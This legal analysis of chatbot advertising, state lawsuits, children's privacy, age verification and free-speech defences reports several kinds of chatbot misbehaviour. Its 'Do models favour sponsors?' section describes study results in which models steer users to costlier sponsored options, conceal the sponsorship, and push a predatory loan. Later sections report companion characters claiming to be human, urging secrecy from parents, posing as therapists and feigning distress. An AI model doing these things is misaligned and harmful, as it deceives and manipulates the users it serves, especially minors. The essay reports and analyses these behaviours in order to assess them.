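OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the reply, while a separate language model reads the conversation and proposes ads. This makes the promise plausible, but advertising could still affect answers indirectly. For example, OpenAI could choose between two versions of ChatGPT partly by how much advertising revenue each brings in, though there is no public evidence that it does.

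When the ads began, OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that answers would "always remain" independent, but that it would add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), Battelle thought the first ads looked harmless, much as Google's and Facebook's once had, and expected them to become far more sophisticated. By September OpenAI was testing Sponsored Agents, which let people click an ad and then chat with an agent sponsored by a business, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*.

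Other companies have taken different approaches:

- Google has tested ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. It is now hiring an engineering director to build ads into its Gemini chatbot, using context from several messages, according to Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*.
- Microsoft put ads into Bing Chat, the forerunner of its Copilot chatbot, in March 2023, according to press reports cited in *Sponsored Question Answering* (2024).
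- Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram since December 2025, in most countries. It says it does not use sensitive topics such as health and religion.
- Elon Musk, who owns xAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from its chatbot, Grok.
- Anthropic was keeping its chatbot, Claude, free of ads as of March 2026, according to *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*, a software vendor's guide.

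### Four practices and the rules that apply

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy, and an invented shoemaker called Acme wants the sale. Acme's money could affect the conversation in four ways:

- **Labelled ad.** The chatbot answers normally, and a marked ad for Acme appears below.
- **Paid mention.** The answer itself recommends Acme's shoes because Acme paid.
- **Tilted answer.** The chatbot leaves out a cheaper rival because of Acme's payment, and nothing in the answer looks like promotion.
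- **Intimate targeting.** Acme's ad appears because the user confided last month that a doctor had warned them about their weight.

Under the FTC's 2015 policy statement on disguised advertising, an ad is deceptive if its format misleads reasonable consumers into thinking it isn't an ad, even if every claim about the product is true. FTC staff had already applied this idea to search engines in letters sent in 2002 and 2013, reasoning that people expect results to be ranked by relevance, not payment. In the 2013 letters, staff advised companies to mark paid results with a clear label nearby and with shading or a border. The letters don't bind state courts, but judges who look to the FTC for guidance would probably give them some weight.

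ChatGPT's labelled ads seem to follow this advice fairly closely. A state could still challenge a label that many people overlook, or the promise that ads do not influence answers. That promise is a factual claim, so a state could use OpenAI's records to prove it false.

A paid mention inside an answer is much riskier. The 2013 letters advised that a voice assistant should disclose paid results aloud, so a notice on a chatbot's settings page would hardly be enough. In a 2023 blog post, FTC staff wrote that generative AI output should likewise clearly separate paid from unpaid content.

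The FTC's Endorsement Guides support the same conclusion. They define an endorsement as an advertising message that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. If the endorser has been paid and the audience would not expect it, the payment needs a clear disclosure. In 2023 the FTC extended the guides to endorsers that only appear to be people, such as computer-generated influencers. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice will normally take the reply as the chatbot's own assessment, so Acme's payment would need a disclosure next to the recommendation.

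The best precedent for an answer tilted by payment is the FTC's 2020 case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU called its rankings objective while selling the higher positions, and the company agreed to pay $350,000. A chatbot company that sold the order of its recommendations would be in a similar position. This is harder to detect in a chatbot because each user gets a different answer, so there is no fixed ranking to compare with the payments. Earning a commission does not prove a tilt, since a company can earn one and still recommend the best product.

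Intimate targeting raises a different problem, because an honest, clearly labelled ad can still exploit something the user said in confidence. Such targeting is deceptive if it contradicts what the company promised. In 2023 the FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had promised to keep customers' health information private and then shared it with Facebook and others for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. OpenAI, by contrast, chooses the ads itself and says it does not share conversations with advertisers.

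A state may therefore need a health-privacy law. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent before a company processes health data for purposes beyond the service a consumer requested. Violating the act also violates the state's UDAP law, so Washington could base a UDAP claim on it. A chatbot does not need to choose an ad to answer a question about sleep, so the dispute would probably be over whether the user had validly consented.

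### Do users notice?

For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product placements into its answers and tested it with 179 participants. Between 67% and 88% of participants, depending on the version, noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. In all, 35% said they could not detect chatbot ads, and another 30% said it depended on the circumstances, such as whether they had asked for a recommendation.

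Some versions displayed a "sponsored" icon, but about half of the participants asked about it said they hadn't noticed it. A state could use this finding to argue that the format misleads a significant minority of users, but it is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT's current ads, which appear outside the answer. A company defending a small icon inside an answer would need better results from its own tests.

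There is less evidence on whether sponsored content changes people's choices. Some participants asked the chatbot follow-up questions about the advertised products, and some said its replies influenced them, especially in a version that used GPT-4o. This shows interest, but not that anyone bought something they would otherwise have rejected.

ChatGPT's labelled ads appear to sell products. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WorkMagic, an advertising measurement company, found a statistically significant increase in sales for the wellness brand Dose, with 67% of the additional purchases coming from new customers. OpenAI published the result to attract advertisers, so it may not be typical. The increase also doesn't show that the ads are deceptive, since honest ads are meant to increase sales too.

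### Do models favour sponsors?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models respond when a company asks them to favour its sponsors. They had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The system instructions encouraged, but did not require, each model to prioritise certain airlines whose tickets earned the company a commission. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a cheaper unsponsored one.

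Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged.

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight that had no sponsor. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The table shows results for five models:

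| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when raising an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Of the five models, Claude favoured the sponsor least often but was the most likely to hide the sponsorship, so a company needs to test for both problems. The study found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. A state would therefore have to rely mainly on what the models left out and how they described the flights. Grok, for example, nearly always described the sponsored alternative more favourably than the flight the customer had requested.

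Even when the researchers instructed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to consider only the customer's interests, the rate at which they recommended the sponsored flight often exceeded 90%. A company that cited such an instruction in its defence would still need to show that its model followed it. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan 71% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), removed the preference for sponsors in every model. This remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products. A company might cite the result to argue that customers can avoid the harm, but people have little reason to add such a request if they don't know that a sponsor is involved.

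These experiments show that a company could make a chatbot's answers substantially favor advertisers with a few sentences of instructions, though the models tested are no longer the newest. They do not show that ChatGPT favors advertisers, and OpenAI says it keeps advertisers from influencing ChatGPT's answers.

### Insomnia and a supplement

Suppose an adult tells ChatGPT that they have slept badly for three weeks. It suggests a regular bedtime and a visit to the doctor if the problem continues. A labelled ad for a $30 magnesium supplement appears below the reply.

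It is unclear whether OpenAI's rules would allow this ad. In February the company said that ads in its test could not appear near topics such as health. Its help page still says it does not place ads near personal health conversations. But OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on November 20, 2026, exclude conversations about a "sensitive health condition" and do not automatically exclude a passing reference. They also allow approved US advertisers to promote dietary supplements case by case. In August, Search Engine Journal pointed out that OpenAI was admitting some health advertisers but had not updated its February announcement.

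The ad could be deceptive for several reasons, such as claiming without evidence that the supplement cures insomnia. The advertiser would be the obvious defendant, and some UDAP laws protect publishers. Florida's, for example, exempts those who distribute material for others without actually knowing that it breaks the law. OpenAI could find that defence harder to use if its own tools had written the claim. In its *Ad tools terms*, OpenAI tells advertisers that it does not guarantee that such text is accurate or lawful, but a contract with an advertiser cannot remove a state's power to sue.

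The ad would also be deceptive if it looked like part of ChatGPT's advice, or if ChatGPT recommended the supplement because its maker had paid. Even a truthful, well-labelled ad could make OpenAI's statements about health conversations misleading. OpenAI might reply that the February promise covered only a test, or that poor sleep is not a sensitive condition. The first reply does not address the help page, and the second depends on a distinction that an ordinary reader of that page would probably not expect. The state would also have to show that the promise mattered, for example by leading people to confide more in ChatGPT.

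If OpenAI had made no promise and the ad was accurate, the state would need to argue unfairness. Many small losses on a useless supplement could add up to a substantial injury, and some buyers might delay treatment for a serious condition such as sleep apnoea. But adults can ignore a labelled ad, so the state would probably fail to show that buyers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, unless the targeting made the ad much harder to ignore. Its case would be stronger if OpenAI had used weeks of late-night messages to pick out exhausted, desperate people. OpenAI could argue that ads pay for free access, but the state could answer that an ad for groceries would also raise money.

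If the user is 15, OpenAI's rules should have prevented the ad. The company says it shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, based on stated age and age prediction. Failing to identify one minor would not make that statement false, but frequent failures that OpenAI knew about might make it misleading. OpenAI also shows ads to people who are not logged in, though only ads suitable for all audiences, so a teenager could see ads without an account.

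A court would judge the ad by how a reasonable 15-year-old would understand it. The unfairness claim would also be stronger, because a teenager is less able to judge a supplement's claims or risks. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that showing the ad to a teenager has benefits when its own policy is to give up that revenue. COPPA would not help the state, because it does not cover 15-year-olds.

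### State inquiries

Published descriptions of the 42-state subpoena, such as Harvey's, don't make clear whether its request about advertising meant ads inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT, or both. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* mentions no claim about ads inside chats in its account of the state's complaint. The reported claims in the later state suits aren't about such ads either. No state case over advertising inside a chatbot conversation has reached judgment.

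Investigators could test some of OpenAI's promises without its internal documents. They could open adult and teenage accounts, describe insomnia in many ways and record which ads appear. It would be much harder to prove from outside that the chatbot's answers were secretly biased towards sponsors, because a suspicious recommendation might be an ordinary error. To prove bias, a state would need the company's contracts with advertisers, its system instructions and the results of its internal tests.

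## Children and teenagers

Most of the state suits over chatbots' effects on users focus mainly on children. A user's age affects what is likely to mislead them, what harm they can avoid, whether they can agree to a company's terms, and what the company must do once it knows how old they are. The law also treats a ten-year-old very differently from a sixteen-year-old.

### How age changes the analysis

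Most adults know that a chatbot's claim to be human is false, but a ten-year-old may believe it. Teenagers fall in between. The American Psychological Association warns that teenagers are less likely than adults to question the accuracy and intent of a chatbot's statements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), a commentary by lawyers who advise companies. A state can therefore argue that a chatbot's claims of friendship deceive children even if adults would take them as politeness.

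A court deciding whether a harm to a child was reasonably avoidable has to decide whether the child's choices matter or the parent's. In 2014 the FTC sued Amazon because children playing games on its devices had spent real money without their parents' consent. Amazon said parents could have used its controls or asked for refunds. A federal judge ruled for the FTC in 2016, reasoning that many parents did not know the charges were possible and so could not reasonably avoid them.

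The same reasoning fits a parent who doesn't know that a child talks to a companion chatbot at night. It fits even better if the chatbot encourages secrecy, as the states say some Character.AI characters did (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). OpenAI can point to the parental controls it introduced in September 2025, which let a parent set quiet hours and turn off memory. But the teenager has to agree to link the accounts and can later unlink them, although ChatGPT then tells the parent. The controls therefore work best when the teenager already cooperates.

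Children can also cancel most contracts, so a company is in a weak position if it relies on its terms of use to show that a fourteen-year-old agreed to let it train models on their chats. The terms matter less in a state's own suit, because the attorney general is not a party to them.

### Under 13 and over 13

COPPA, the 1998 federal law on children's data, requires an online service to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects personal data from a child under 13. Parents can also see the data and have it deleted. The FTC updated its COPPA rules in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies may no longer keep children's data indefinitely, and the FTC said they need separate consent before giving that data to another company to train AI.

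COPPA applies if a service is directed to children, or if its operator actually knows that it is collecting a child's data. A company that asks for a birth date and gets one in 2016 knows that the user is a child. Awkwardly, the knowledge rule can therefore favor companies that never ask, since they may be able to say truthfully that they did not know.

A state does not have to prove that a company knew its users were children if it can show that the service is directed to children. The FTC looks at evidence such as the service's subject matter, its use of animated characters and its actual audience. This argument is more promising against Character.AI, which has hosted characters from Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street, than against ChatGPT. But Character.AI could respond that most of its users are adults and that users created many of the characters.

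State attorneys general can sue under COPPA, but only in federal court. Florida instead treats the alleged COPPA violation as a predicate violation of its own UDAP law. It is also seeking an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from under-13s without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Kentucky disclaims any federal claim in its suit against Character.AI and says it cites federal law only to show what standards a fair company would follow. Kentucky's approach is a safer way to stay in state court, but the state must then prove that the conduct also violated Kentucky law.

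COPPA does not protect anyone aged 13 or over. Sewell Setzer, whose mother brought the 2024 suit against Character.AI, was 14 when he died, and Adam Raine was 16. For teenagers, a state has to rely on deception or unfairness claims, or on a state law that covers everyone under 18.

### Kentucky v. Character Technologies

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on January 8, 2026. This appears to be the first state suit against a company whose main product is a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, but Utah had sued Snap over Snapchat in June 2025 under state consumer-protection and privacy laws. Part of that suit concerns My AI, a chatbot inside the app, which Utah says advised a supposed 15-year-old on hiding the smell of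 alcohol and marijuana.

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) criticizes Character.AI's human-like characters, weak content filters, lack of parental controls, and a voice mode in which teenagers could allegedly find explicit role-play. It also objects to characters labelled "psychologist" or "doctor" that gave minors mental-health advice. Kentucky alleges that the company designed its characters to create emotional bonds, and that children cannot reliably tell such "friends" from real ones.

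Kentucky also says in its complaint that people spend more than two billion minutes a month talking to the characters. With about 20 million monthly users, that comes to roughly 100 minutes each, or a little over three minutes a day. This average is too low to suggest compulsive use by most people, so Kentucky will need figures on the heaviest users and how many of them are children.

Kentucky cites the founders' earlier work at Google as evidence that they knew of the danger, because Google had declined to release LaMDA, a conversational model they helped build. Shazeer said in 2023 that large companies worry about launching products that can say anything, and that he wanted to build Character.AI and "launch as fast as we can". This is good evidence of haste but weaker evidence that he expected the product to harm children, since a large company may also hold back a chatbot to avoid embarrassment.

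Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act forbids unfair as well as deceptive practices, but it defines "unfair" as unconscionable, so the state can't win on unfairness merely by showing that a feature did more harm than good. A child's inability to judge the product should help the state, since exploiting that inability is close to the usual meaning of unconscionable conduct. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the state also alleges that Character Technologies repurposed users' existing data to tune its model and hid how it used children's data.

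The claims under the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act look weaker. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, as The Record notes, a week before the state sued. It normally gives a company 30 days' notice to fix a problem before the attorney general can go to court, so Character Technologies could argue that these claims are premature. The act's special rules for children also stop applying at age 13. CompliancePoint's *Kentucky AG Sues AI Chatbot Company* lists the data at issue, which includes chat logs, emotional disclosures and statements about health.

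Kentucky is seeking an injunction, the company's profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,000 for each wilful violation of the consumer-protection law. That law raises the maximum to $10,000 when a business targets people aged 60 or over, but has no similar increase for children.

Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chats for under-18s by late November. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then reduced the limit further. Kentucky says the ban did not cover Stories, a feature in which minors could set up scenes that allegedly included explicit relationships and violence, and that children could get around the ban by entering a false birth date. The company can argue that the change makes an injunction less urgent, but the change doesn't excuse anything that happened in the previous three years.

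No court had reported a decision on Kentucky's claims by early December 2026. As with Pennsylvania's suit, the company's bankruptcy does not necessarily stop the case. A court could still set a penalty, but to collect it Kentucky would have to file a claim in the bankruptcy alongside the company's other creditors.

### Texas v. OpenAI

Texas brought two counts against OpenAI and Sam Altman on October 23, 2026, one for deception and one under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, a 2023 law that protects everyone under 18. The act bars companies from sharing or selling a minor's personal information without a parent's permission and requires them to give parents tools to control privacy settings, according to the Texas Attorney General's announcement of an earlier investigation of Character.AI and other companies. A violation of the act automatically counts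 as a deceptive practice under the state's UDAP law, and only the attorney general can sue over a violation.

Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification "whatsoever", that the paid version asks for an age without checking it, and that OpenAI neither verifies parents nor gives them the required tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). By October 2026, OpenAI had been estimating users' ages for nine months, so the allegation about age checks is too broad, though it is more accurate for people who use ChatGPT without logging in. The SCOPE Act also generally requires a service to ask users their age, which is a much lighter duty than verifying it.

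A more basic problem is that the act covers only services on which users can interact socially with one another, create profiles and post content that others can see. Texas can point to ChatGPT's group chats and links for sharing conversations. But most of the harm it describes happened in private conversations with a chatbot, which legislators don't seem to have had in mind when they wrote a law about social media.

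Courts have blocked parts of the SCOPE Act as unconstitutionally vague, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and Texas has continued to enforce the rest. In August 2026, the state asked a federal appeals court to revisit a challenge to the act (MLex, *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act*, 2026).

Texas wants a court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. It also wants a court-approved independent evaluator to review each new model before Texans can use it. The proposed ban goes well beyond the SCOPE Act, which assumes that minors will use online services and gives their parents some control. If OpenAI's fault was failing to provide those controls, the natural remedy is to make it provide them. To justify shutting out every minor, Texas would need to prove its deception count and show that no milder remedy would work.

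When Attorney General Ken Paxton filed the case, he was running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. Klibanoff (2026) adds in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas had taken no action against Musk over sexual images made with Grok. These facts give OpenAI a reason to question the state's motives, but they have no bearing on whether the company told parents the truth.

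### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high costs, dealings with regulators and possible legal liabilities. Costs look like the main reason. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to 404 Media figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

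The assets for sale in Character.AI's bankruptcy included users' conversations, in which they had described their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. In a test by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) takes this example from the notice that 40 attorneys general filed in the bankruptcy court. If a company is responsible for what its characters tell people, selling those conversations could break a promise it made to them. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its written privacy policy allowed the transfer.

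In 2000 Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop, tried to sell customer data that it had promised never to share, and the FTC and many states objected. Congress responded in 2005 by requiring an independent ombudsman to advise the bankruptcy judge if a sale would conflict with the seller's privacy policy. On October 30, the judge in the Character.AI case encouraged but did not require the appointment of an ombudsman, and a Justice Department official appointed one on November 18.

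The attorneys general intervened partly because a bankruptcy sale can be completed long before any state's investigation or lawsuit ends. Their October notice set nine conditions for a buyer of the platform and its data. The standard sale contract that the company filed in November included none of these conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Under the contract, state investigations would also not count as a serious change in the business, which would make it harder for a buyer to withdraw because of them.

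On November 20 the states went further and asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data from the sale, along with any models trained on it. They cited FTC cases in which companies had to destroy algorithms as well as data. In 2022 the diet company WW had to delete models built with data from children under 13 who used its Kurbo app. These orders show that the remedy is practical, but because they came from settlements, they do not establish when a bankruptcy judge must impose it.

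The company says that the winning bidder will not receive under-18 users' accounts or the associated data (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). This is a substantial concession, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. The account of a twelve-year-old who claimed to be 20 would presumably be transferred with the adults' accounts. The models are also part of the sale, and deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has already learned from them. Jones notes that the company told its proposed buyer it had kept records of the source of each model's transferred training data and the consents that applied. The court could use those records to check whether children's data went into the models.

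*Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, was formed in November 2026 and is owned by a venture fund. The company has said it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. UDAP laws will apply to whatever it does with the platform, but it could abandon a promise in a press release much more easily than a condition in a court order. The judge was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

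### State chatbot laws

Several states have passed laws that set more specific requirements for chatbot companies. The table compares four laws that were in force in December 2026 with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| State | Who is covered | Required notices | Limits on engagement features | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Users of mental-health chatbots | That it is AI: before first use, after a week away, and when asked | None, though it restricts advertising based on what users type | State consumer-protection agency |
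| Maine | Consumers who deal with a chatbot in trade | That it is not human, if they might otherwise be misled | None | The state, under its UDAP law |
| New York | All users of AI companions | That it is not human: at the start and every three hours | None | Attorney general |
| California | All users of companion chatbots, with extra rules for known minors | That it is AI, if a reasonable person might be misled; for known minors, a break reminder every three hours | None | Injured users |
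| Washington (2027) | All users of companion chatbots, with extra rules for minors | That it is AI: every three hours, or every hour for minors | Bans manipulative techniques with minors | The state and injured consumers, under its UDAP law |

New York, California and Washington also require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Oregon passed a similar law that takes effect on the same day as Washington's and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

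It is unclear which of these laws cover ChatGPT. California's definition includes any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which describes ChatGPT fairly well. New York's covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. OpenAI could say that it designed ChatGPT as a general assistant, even if some people treat it as a companion.

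Based on OpenAI's figure for teenagers' average use, few teenagers would ever see a three-hour reminder on ChatGPT. Neither the reminder nor a daily time limit addresses dangerous advice given early in a conversation.

Washington's law is much more ambitious. Among other things, it forbids companion chatbots from feigning loneliness, guilt or distress when a minor tries to end a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found such replies in several companion apps, and they are hard to challenge under a general unfairness test. In Washington, the reply itself can be a violation if the company failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it, and a violation is automatically an unfair or deceptive practice. California's legislature considered banning unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but removed the ban before passing the bill.

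Maine likewise makes a breach of its chatbot law a UDAP violation. California's chatbot law mentions only suits by injured users, but the attorney general could also enforce it indirectly through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers almost any unlawful business practice. New York's law sets its own penalties, of up to $15,000 a day, rather than relying on a UDAP statute.

California's extra duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. If software estimates that a user is probably 15, it is unclear whether the company "knows" that the user is a minor. Another California law, due to take effect in January 2027, should settle many of these cases. It will require phones and computers to send apps the user's age group, and will treat an app's developer as knowing that age group once it is sent.

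### Checking a user's age

The simplest way to determine a user's age is to ask. This costs almost nothing and collects little data, but many children lie. In 2022 the British regulator Ofcom found that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had given an adult's age. A company that relies only on stated age therefore has difficulty claiming that it keeps children out.

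Age prediction estimates a user's age from their behaviour and account details. OpenAI began using it widely in January 2026, with signals such as how long an account has existed, when its owner is active and what age they gave. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the teenage version of ChatGPT, and adults can correct a mistake by submitting a selfie or an identity document. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults.

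Even a fairly accurate system makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose 100 million adults and 10 million teenagers use a chatbot, and the system misclassifies 12% of the teenagers as adults and 5% of the adults as teenagers. It would give 1.2 million teenagers the adult version and 5 million adults the teenage one. More than a third of the people using the teenage version would be adults. The company could identify more teenagers by making the system more cautious, but it would then ask more adults for a selfie or a passport.

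Software can also estimate age from a face. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the most accurate algorithm on a large set of visa photographs was off by 3.1 years on average. That is accurate enough to tell a ten-year-old from a thirty-year-old, but not a seventeen-year-old from an eighteen-year-old. Identity documents are much more precise, but some people don't have one, and collecting them creates the risk of a breach. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which users had submitted mainly to dispute decisions about their age.

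Checking age can mean collecting data from the children COPPA protects. The FTC said in February 2026 that it would not enforce COPPA against certain services that collect data only to determine age, if they delete it promptly and meet other conditions.

A state that pleads unfairness probably has its strongest case against a company that relies on the birth dates users enter even though its own records suggest that many of them are children. Such a company could instead predict users' ages, which is practical and requires no documents from most users. A state would have a harder time arguing that a company must check everyone's passport, because the loss of privacy would fall mainly on adults.

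### Teenage versions and bans

Banning minors from using chatbots would protect only those who obey the ban, and it would also deprive them of any help they get from chatbots. In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, led by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND, 13% said they had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those had found the advice helpful. People can find bad advice helpful, so this does not show that chatbots improve teenagers' mental health. But a court that bans minors from using chatbots should expect some teenagers to lose a source of advice they value and might not replace.

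California Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar objection in October 2025 when he vetoed a bill to keep minors away from companion chatbots that might foreseeably harm them. He said the restrictions were so broad that they could unintentionally ban minors from using such products entirely.

The objection is much stronger for ChatGPT than for Character.AI. A teenager who loses open-ended chats with an invented girlfriend may miss them badly, especially if the change is sudden, but a ban on ChatGPT would take away homework help as well. Some teenagers would also lie about their age and end up with the adult version, which has weaker protections.

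A separate version for teenagers avoids most of these losses if it works. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its published rules for models in December 2025 and released ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. But Bot Mutiny reports that by October the advocacy group Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers. The name "ChatGPT for Teens" also creates a legal risk for OpenAI, because parents may reasonably take it as a claim that the company has made the product suitable for teenagers.

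## Free speech, platform immunity and federal preemption

A state can prove that a chatbot's design is unfair or deceptive and still lose, because the Constitution and federal statutes override state law. Companies' three main federal defences are that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, that Section 230 protects online services from claims over other people's content, and that federal policy on AI displaces state law. Judges have often rejected the first two early in a case, when they assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. No appeals court appears to have decided how any of the three applies to a chatbot's answers.

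### The First Amendment argument

The First Amendment limits what government may do about speech, and it applies to court judgments as well as statutes. A chatbot company can use it as follows:

1. A chatbot's answers are speech.
2. The company has a right to publish them, or its users have a right to read them.
3. A penalty or injunction over harmful answers would restrict that speech because of its content.
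4. The answers do not belong to a category that the First Amendment leaves largely unprotected, such as incitement or fraud.
5. Government can restrict other speech because of its content only by narrow means and for a compelling reason, which the state does not have.

Character Technologies used a version of this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit that Megan Garcia brought after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company cited a long line of decisions rejecting claims that speech had led a minor to suicide or murder. It also argued that the court order Garcia sought would fundamentally change its chatbots and so infringe its users' right to receive speech.

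Garcia replied that speech requires an intention to convey something, and that a language model has no intentions in the human sense (National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic, supported this position in a brief and pointed out that copyright law also denies protection to work that no human created.

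### What the court decided in Garcia

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom the law barred from buying beer. But she found that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", and she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that they were.

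Conway relied partly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The majority reasoned that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether that still holds if the company leaves the decisions to an AI tool, since no person may have chosen to express anything. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to Barrett's example.

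In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that speech consists of stringing words together, and that Judge Conway should have asked who was speaking. He also notes that Barrett's opinion isn't binding law. His first objection is persuasive. An explanation of tax law conveys ideas to its reader whoever or whatever composed it. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda, relying on the rights of the readers rather than those of the foreign senders. But Conway's ruling was narrow. She did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and she left the company free to argue the point again with more evidence.

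No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, so other judges can follow it or ignore it. FIRE, a free-speech group that thinks AI output is speech, explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at this stage. Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, according to Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases.

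The order also helps states because Conway let Garcia proceed under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which Florida's attorney general now uses against OpenAI. Garcia had identified characters that insisted they were real people and others labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist". Goldman responds that these were editorial content or something like gameplay, not marketing. If a higher court agrees with him, states will find it much harder to treat a chatbot's replies as deceptive trade practices, though they could still challenge a company's advertisements.

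Later cases have not settled whether chatbot output is speech. In October 2026 OpenAI was still relying on the First Amendment in a suit by a widow whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In April a federal judge in California let claims over a murder-suicide proceed, including one under the state's unfair competition law, but the judge ruled only on whether to defer to a similar case in state court (Mealey's *Colorado River Doesn't Require Abstention In OpenAI Murder-Suicide Case* (2026)).

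### Why false advertising gets little protection

Deception claims about advertising largely avoid this dispute. The Supreme Court began protecting commercial speech, roughly speech that proposes a sale, in a 1976 case about advertising the prices of prescription drugs. It reasoned that consumers need information to make good choices. Misleading advertisements undermine those choices, and in 1980 the Court confirmed that government may ban them. A company also knows its own product well and has a financial reason to keep advertising, so the risk of a penalty is less likely to make it withhold true information.

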